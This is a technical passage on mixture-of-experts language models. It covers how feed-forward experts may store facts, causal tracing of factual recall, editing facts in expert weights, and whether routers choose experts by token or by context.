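The result fits the finding of Abnar and colleagues that MoEs gain more than dense models from writing out their reasoning. It also shows that a model with few active parameters can solve hard problems when it can take many steps. But it does not show that unused experts improve reasoning. Small dense models can also write long answers with little compute, and Prucs and colleagues found that this let some with 1 to 8 billion parameters match others with more than 30 billion while using less compute. Isolating the experts' contribution would require comparing an MoE with a dense model that has the same number of active parameters and the same training.

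Age is again a possible cause. The MoEs date from 2025, while the dense models include several from 2024, before training for long reasoning became common. Prucs and colleagues themselves report that efficiency improved with release date. They measure it as average accuracy divided by the logarithm of the computation used:

efficiency = average accuracy / log₁₀(operations per answer)

This measure falls only slightly as computation increases. A model with 60 per cent accuracy scores 4.29 if it uses 10¹⁴ operations and 4.00 if it uses ten times as many. The upward trend therefore mostly reflects rising accuracy, and is weak evidence about whether newer models need less computation to reach a given accuracy.

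The hardest tests are also short. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so a model that gets half of them right, with one attempt at each, has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The MoEs' lead on several tests is better evidence than their position on any one test. But each chart shows GPT-OSS three times, at low, medium and high reasoning effort, so the lead comes from fewer separate MoEs than there are points.

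## What the results say about feed-forward layers as stores of facts

Recall rises with total parameters in both small experimental models and released ones, and nearly all of an MoE's parameters are in its experts. This suggests that experts store facts. The evidence supports the modest claim that feed-forward weights can store facts, but not the stronger claims that facts are stored only there or that storing facts is all feed-forward layers do.

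### Keys and values

The usual account of how a feed-forward layer could store a fact comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They treat each row of the layer's first matrix as a key, kᵢ, and the corresponding row of the second matrix as a value, vᵢ. For an input vector x, and leaving out a constant term, the output is then

y = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

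The product x · kᵢ measures how well the input x matches the key kᵢ, and f sets negative results to zero. If a layer has three keys and the products are 2, −1 and 0.5, its output is 2v₁ + 0.5v₃. To store the capital of France, a layer could have a key that matches vectors combining "France" with "capital of", and a value that makes "Paris" more likely as the next word.

The formula holds for any layer of this shape, so it does not show what a layer has learned. To find out, Geva and colleagues examined the keys of a trained model with 16 layers and 4,096 keys in each. For each of 160 sampled keys, they found the 25 training passages that matched it best. Graduate students then looked for patterns in these passages and found at least one for every key. Most patterns in the lower layers concerned wording, such as passages ending in "substitutes", while more of those in the upper layers concerned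 meaning, such as passages about television shows.

The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked word was the one that followed its key's best-matching passage in up to 3.5 per cent of cases, far above the 0.0004 per cent expected by chance. In the lower ten layers, the rate was close to zero. The study shows that keys detect patterns and that some values predict what follows them. But most of its examples are turns of phrase and topics, so the claim that layers store facts such as France's capital in the same way needs further evidence.

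An MoE fits the formula with one extra step. Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MoEEdit*, describe each expert as a key-value memory of its own. If gₙ is the router's weight for expert n, and cₙᵢ measures how well the input matches that expert's key i, the output is

y = Σₙ gₙ Σᵢ cₙᵢ vₙᵢ, with the first sum over the chosen experts.

In most recent models, the experts have a third matrix, so cₙᵢ is the product of two matches. The router also works by matching. It compares x with one learned vector per expert, and each expert it selects then compares x with its own block of keys. A layer with 64 experts and 1,024 keys in each has 65,536 keys, but with top-2 routing it compares a token with only 64 router vectors and 2,048 keys. A key contributes nothing if the router does not select its expert, even if the key would match x perfectly.

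### From more experts to stored facts

The argument from expert scaling to fact storage has four steps:

1. Adding experts adds almost nothing but feed-forward weights.
2. Recall rises as the number of experts grows, for random phone numbers as well as trivia.
3. The questions come without documents, so the additional answers must come from the model's weights.
4. The only substantial addition is to the feed-forward weights, so these must be holding the additional facts.

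The last step does not necessarily follow, because adding experts could improve recall even if their weights contain none of the facts. The new experts might take over other work, such as predicting common phrases, and so free attention weights to store more facts.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) largely close this gap in *Physics of Language Models* by measuring storage in bits. They trained models on invented biographies, each giving a person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. Because they drew the details at random, they knew exactly how much information the text contained. A birth date is one of 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 possibilities, which takes 16.0 bits to record. The city takes 7.6 bits, the university 8.2, the subject 6.6, the employer 8.0 and the person's pronoun 1. The place of work adds no bits because it follows from the employer. The total is 47.6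 bits per person, not counting the name.

They used each model's prediction errors to estimate the smallest number of bits it must have stored, then divided this by its total parameters. Dense GPT-2 models reached about 2 bits per parameter when each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each had appeared 100 times.

They then replaced each feed-forward layer with 32 smaller experts, and each token used only one of them. A model of width d then has 4d² attention weights and 64d² expert weights per layer, and each token uses about 9 per cent of the total. Even so, the dense models stored only 1.3 times as much per total parameter after each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1.5 times as much after 100. The phone-book experiment, which used a coarser measure, is consistent with this.

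At about 1.5 bits per parameter, such a layer accounts for roughly 105d² bits. If attention held all of them, each of its 4d² weights would have to store about 26 bits, 13 times as many as in the dense models. Freed attention weights therefore cannot explain the result, and the experts must hold most of the information. The calculation leaves out the vocabulary vectors, which are a small share of the weights in all but the smallest models.

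These rates apply to text that consists almost entirely of facts. When seven-eighths of the training text described other random people, each of whom appeared less than once on average, storage of the useful facts, which appeared 100 times each, fell by a factor of about 20. Storage rates on ordinary web text could therefore be much lower than 1 or 2 bits.

### Facts outside the feed-forward layers

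Allen-Zhu and Li also tested whether a model can store facts without feed-forward layers. In a GPT-2 layer, attention has 4d² weights and the feed-forward layer has 8d². They trained one set of models with feed-forward layers a quarter of the usual size and another with none. After each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training, both sets still stored about 2 bits per parameter.

An attention-only model can store as much as an ordinary one with the same total number of weights, so feed-forward layers are not the only layers that can hold facts. Removing the feed-forward layers while keeping the model's width the same takes away two-thirds of the layer weights, so the model would store about a third as much.

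When each fact appeared 100 times in training, shrinking the feed-forward layers still made almost no difference, but removing them now lowered storage per parameter by a factor of more than 1.5. Feed-forward layers therefore seem to make facts easier to learn, which could matter for facts that appear only occasionally in the training text.

Attention and feed-forward layers can store facts in different ways. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) study a one-layer transformer that reads a subject and a relation, such as "France" and "capital", among irrelevant tokens and must give the answer. They prove that it can answer every question correctly if it has about as many attention weights or about as many feed-forward weights as there are facts, ignoring logarithmic factors and some minimum sizes.

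In the attention version, the weights turn each word into the sum of all the answers that go with it. "France" contributes Paris and the name of the French president, while "capital" contributes Paris, Rome, Tokyo and every other capital. Attention adds the two contributions, and Paris has the highest score because it is the only answer in both. In the feed-forward version, attention only picks out the two words and adds their vectors, and the feed-forward layer maps the sum to the answer.

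Nichani and colleagues trained models on 1,024 facts (32 subjects with 32 relations each) and found that models with fewer feed-forward weights and more attention weights could still answer almost perfectly, as long as attention was large enough to pick out the relevant words. Across models of many shapes, the number of facts stored was proportional to the total number of parameters.

Vocabulary vectors may also store facts. In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the narrowest one-layer model that could memorise a given number of random facts, from 45 to 49,920. They tuned each model extensively and showed it every fact up to 40,000 times. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so the number of attention and feed-forward weights grew with the square of that logarithm. They conclude that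 earlier researchers, who found storage proportional to parameters, trained their models too briefly and tuned them too little.

But a model can't store random facts in fewer bits than they contain. If the trend continued, the attention and feed-forward weights would eventually be too few to hold all the facts, and the vocabulary vectors would have to hold the rest. In this experiment, the model learned those vectors during training, and their number grew with the number of facts. Nichani and colleagues had fixed theirs at random values, so the vectors couldn't store facts. A real language model has a vocabulary of fixed size, so its vectors have much less room for facts.

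None of these experiments shows how an ordinary model divides its facts between attention and feed-forward layers. A model trained without feed-forward layers has to store facts in attention, whereas a model with both might hardly do so. In an MoE with 64 experts, however, attention has only about 2 per cent of a block's weights, so most stored facts have to be in the experts even if attention stores as much per weight as they do.

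### Calculation in feed-forward layers

The formula for keys and values also describes layers that calculate. Suppose the first coordinate of x is a and the second is b. A key with 1 in the first position and −1 in the second gives a − b whenever that is positive, so the layer can subtract without storing an answer for each pair of numbers.

Nakamura and colleagues improved maths scores by raising top-k at a fixed width, and the gain must have come from the experts. Calculation in the experts is a better explanation than retrieval of more facts, although better-trained experts may also have contributed. On the key-value view, a larger top-k lets a token search more keys, but if the gain came from retrieving more facts, trivia scores should have improved too. They hardly changed among models with equal training loss.

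In the dense model that Geva and colleagues studied, a layer rarely seemed to just return a stored item. A typical passage activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the 4,096 keys in a layer. In at least 68 per cent of passages, the layer's top prediction for the next word differed from the top prediction of every individual value. In those cases the layer combined many weak predictions into a new one, which makes it difficult to separate retrieval from calculation.

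Even if feed-forward layers store facts, it doesn't follow that attention does the reasoning. Experiments that widen the whole model can't settle this, because they enlarge attention and the experts together. The graph bound can't settle it either, because it doesn't specify which layer processes the information that attention gathers.

A better test would vary the size of attention, keep the width and the experts fixed, and measure performance on both trivia and maths. Allen-Zhu and Li ran a similar test by training models without feed-forward layers, but they measured only whether those models had stored the biographies.

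### Tracing a fact to an expert

Experts hold facts, but each fact may lie in one expert or be spread over several. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* by damaging a model's answer and then repairing one component at a time.

They used statements with a true and a false ending. For example, "Virginia State Route 33 is located in" could end with "Virginia" or "Milan". The score is the model's logit for the true word minus its logit for the false one. A score of 1 means the true word is about 2.7 times as likely as the false one. They ran each statement normally, then again with random noise added to the vectors of the subject ("Virginia State Route 33"), which lowered the score.

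In the noisy run, they replaced the output of one MoE layer at the last token with its output from the normal run. The rise in the score measures how much the layer contributes. They then restored the contribution of a single expert instead of the whole layer. They chose the layer and the expert on 128 statements and tested them on 128 others:

| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Experts per layer | 128 | 8 |
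| Experts used per token | 8 | 2 |
| Layer tested | 44 (of 48) | 19 (of 32) |
| Rise from restoring the layer | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Rise from restoring the chosen expert | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Chosen expert compared with other active experts | +0.40 | −0.18 |

In Qwen3, a single expert produced about half of the layer's effect and had a much larger effect than the other experts active on the same token. Its contribution was also specific to each statement. When Lu and colleagues inserted the expert's contribution from a different statement, the score fell slightly, by 0.03. But restoring the expert never made the true word the model's first choice.

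This expert was active in 116 of the 128 test statements, whereas an expert chosen at random would be active in about 8, so it is not a store for a few particular facts. It helped most with places, such as where a person worked (1.39) or which region something is in (1.24), and hardly at all with genres (0.02), though each of these averages comes from only five to seven statements. It may supply a general step in answering questions about places rather than the places themselves.

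The selection method also favoured such an expert. Lu and colleagues considered only experts that were active in at least half of the first 128 statements, to avoid picking one that had done well by luck on one or two. This rule would have excluded an expert that held only a small group of facts.

In Mixtral, the chosen expert did worse than the other expert active on the same token. The two together reproduced the layer's effect and raised the score by 0.30 more than randomly chosen pairs did, so the useful unit was the pair. Qwen3's smaller experts might allow narrower roles, but the models also differ in training text, vocabulary and the statements used, so the comparison can't show that the number of experts caused the difference.

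The token position at which values are restored may also matter. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied a similar method to four models and found two places where restoring the original values brought back the answer. One was at the last token of the subject, in the early to middle layers, and mostly involved feed-forward layers. The other was at the position of the answer, in the upper layers, and mostly involved attention. Lu and colleagues restored experts only at the last token of the statement, so they may have traced how the model used a fact it had already retrieved at the subject. They state that their results do not identify where a model stores its knowledge.

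### Editing facts in experts

Gu and colleagues ran a different test, in which they tried to change a fact. They altered the matrices that hold the experts' values so that a model would give a new, false answer to a question. They solved for changes to several experts at once, because the layer adds up the experts' weighted outputs. If the router gives an expert a weight of 0.2, that expert alone would have to change its output by 5 units to change the layer's by 1. Their method divides the change among the experts that are active for the facts being edited.

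They made 1,000 such edits in each of two MoEs. The scores, in per cent, were as follows:

| | Qwen3-30B-A3B, before | after | GPT-OSS-20B, before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New answer to the edited question | 13.3 | 99.3 | 11.8 | 95.9 |
| New answer to rephrased questions | 15.1 | 94.1 | 14.7 | 44.1 |
| Unrelated answers left intact | 84.5 | 81.0 | 84.5 | 81.1 |

Changing expert weights is therefore enough to install a new answer. In GPT-OSS-20B, though, most rephrased questions did not produce the new answer, so many edits seem to have changed the response to a particular wording rather than the fact itself. Successful edits also don't show that the old answer was stored in the edited weights, since a strong new signal in early layers could override a fact stored elsewhere. Gu and colleagues did not test whether editing a single expert would be enough, so the results don't settle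 how widely a fact is spread.

Edits in one layer can also change which experts later layers choose. The paper measures this by dividing the number of experts chosen both before and after the edits by the number chosen at either time. In Qwen3, this overlap was 87 to 90 per cent with the paper's method, which limits how much the input to later routers changes, but only 24 to 30 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning of one layer. Fine-tuning also left only 41 per cent of unrelated answers intact. Later routers may have sent tokens to experts that lacked the relevant facts, but fine-tuning also changed the vectors those experts received, which could have caused the same damage.

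The results for GPT-OSS-20B complicate this explanation. *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (2026) reports an overlap of 28 to 35 per cent for the fine-tuned model. Yet in Gu and colleagues' tests, the fine-tuned model gave the new answer to 58 per cent of rephrased questions, compared with 44 per cent for their own method. A model can evidently give an edited answer even after its routing has changed greatly.

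### The router's part in retrieval

Choosing an expert is part of retrieving a fact only if the choice depends on the subject of the question. If the router responded only to the current token, it would send the word "in" to the same experts after every subject, and only the keys inside those experts could distinguish one subject from another.

Some studies have found that the choice of expert depends mostly on the token. *Semantic Parallelism* (2025) reports that each token tends strongly to go to particular experts whatever the context. Its method counts how often each token goes to each expert in models such as DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B, and uses the counts to predict routing. An earlier study of the OpenMoE models also described routing as independent of context.

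*Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) finds that the token dominates the choice of experts in the first layers but not in the middle ones. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) describes a test on gpt-oss-20b in which the word "apple" appears once in an everyday sentence and once in a passage about programming. The first layer chose largely the same experts in both cases, and the overlap shrank in later layers. This is expected, because attention has by then mixed information from the other words into the token's vector. The same paper suggests that the OpenMoE models had not trained for long enough.

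A router can send a token mostly to certain experts and still choose different ones depending on context. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality* also cites a result by Nuriyev and Kulp, who could reconstruct 91.2 per cent of input tokens from the choice of experts alone. The choices therefore usually identify the token, but they may also carry much more information. A layer that picks 8 of 128 experts has about 1.4 trillion possible combinations, which can encode about 40 bits, while identifying one token in a vocabulary of 100,000 takes only about 17 bits.

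*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) links the router's choice of experts to the words those experts promote. The researchers took 30 experts from OLMoE and wrote test sentences from a description of each one's function. One expert was expected to respond to "the" in "address the elephant in the room", so they measured how much it promoted "room". The router consistently chose the experts for their matching sentences, and in 80 per cent of cases it did not choose them for sentences written for other experts. The 80 per cent figure is weak evidence, because OLMoE uses 8 of 64 experts per layer, so an expert chosen at random would be inactive on 87.5 per cent of tokens. The examples are also closer to familiar phrases than to facts.

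Lu and colleagues' results for Mixtral provide more direct evidence about facts. They added noise only to the vectors of the subject, so the last token of the statement was the same with and without the noise. Yet in 70 of the 128 test statements, the router at layer 19 chose at least one different expert for that token, and in 9 of them it chose two different ones. The choice therefore often depends on the subject, as it would if the router did part of the search. In the other 58 statements, the router chose the same pair despite the noise.

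A change in which experts the router chooses does not by itself show that the model needs that choice to find the answer. When Lu and colleagues restored an expert's contribution, they restored both its output and the router's original decision to use it. Forcing the noisy run to use the original experts, without restoring their outputs, would show how much the answer depends on the choice alone.
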